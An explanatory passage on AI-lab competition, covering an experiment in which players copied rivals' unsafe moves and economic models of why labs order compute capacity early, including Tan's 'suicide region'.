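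The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. The clearest was that players copied unsafe moves. When a player had just played safe and was level in the race, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of choosing unsafe next by about 1.9, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. The estimate barely changed when the researchers accounted for the player's first move.

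The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that players take more risks when they fall behind, is weaker than the evidence that they copy their rivals. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent, but only one of the two fullest analyses found this statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.048). For a player who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the estimate instead linked a larger lead to more risk-taking.

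Even the copying result came from an exploratory search, and it is a correlation, because each move depends on everything that happened before it. The players risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster would also hurt people outside the race. Most importantly, the experiment had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it can't show how much competition added to unsafe behaviour. It does suggest that people lower their standards when they see a competitor do so, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies have allowed those companies to respond in a similar way.

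### Why order capacity before rivals do?

The labs in Gan's model receive more compute automatically, so the model doesn't explain why real labs sign contracts for so much compute so early. One possible reason, which economists have long studied, is to keep competitors out of the market. Fudenberg and the economist Jean Tirole worked on a version of this idea in 1983.

Suppose capacity costs 50 cents for each dollar of sales, as in the ordering example. A lab with a take-or-pay contract owes the 50 cents whatever happens, so in a price war it would rather sell a dollar's worth of service for 20 cents than leave its chips idle. A newcomer that hasn't ordered yet will order only if it expects to earn at least 50 cents for the same service. If it foresees a price war, it stays out, which makes the early order worthwhile for the first lab.

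This account fits AI labs poorly. It works only if rivals believe the commitment and haven't made their own. OpenAI announced enormous plans but could cancel many of them, and Anthropic, Google and Meta kept buying capacity. Owning capacity doesn't reliably shut out competitors either, since SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to one of its own. The lead must also last long enough to repay the cost. A report from the research organisation RAND describes one view that rivals will erode any early lead in AGI by investing and imitating, and another that a leader could become permanently dominant. So far, leads have been short. Anthropic started 2026 with less capacity than OpenAI but overtook it in revenue within months.

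Fear of being shut out is a better explanation. Tan points out that, in standard theory, a company should delay an investment when the future is very uncertain, because it can learn more before it pays. Suppose a block of capacity costs $10 billion and will bring in $20 billion if demand is strong or $4 billion if it is weak, with equal odds. Ordering now gives an expected profit of $2 billion. Waiting, and ordering only if demand is strong, gives an even chance of a $10 billion profit, or $5 billion on average, so a lab without rivals should wait.

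If the chance that someone else will take the capacity first is above 60 percent, waiting is worth less than $2 billion and the lab should order now. In Tan's model, a lab may invest even when it expects to lose money, if being left behind would be worse. He calls these conditions the "suicide region".

Shortages of chips, turbines and memory make the fear reasonable, but a late buyer isn't always shut out. In the example, if the lab could still get the capacity later for $15 billion, waiting would be worth $2.5 billion and would still be the better choice. Ordering early would pay off only if the late price exceeded $16 billion, a premium of 60 percent. Anthropic found a great deal of capacity at short notice in 2026, but it hasn't published the average premium it paid.

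Little evidence suggests that either company has reached Tan's suicide region. Altman and Amodei both defend their orders by citing the revenue they expect, and a lab that foresaw such revenue growth would order early even without rivals.
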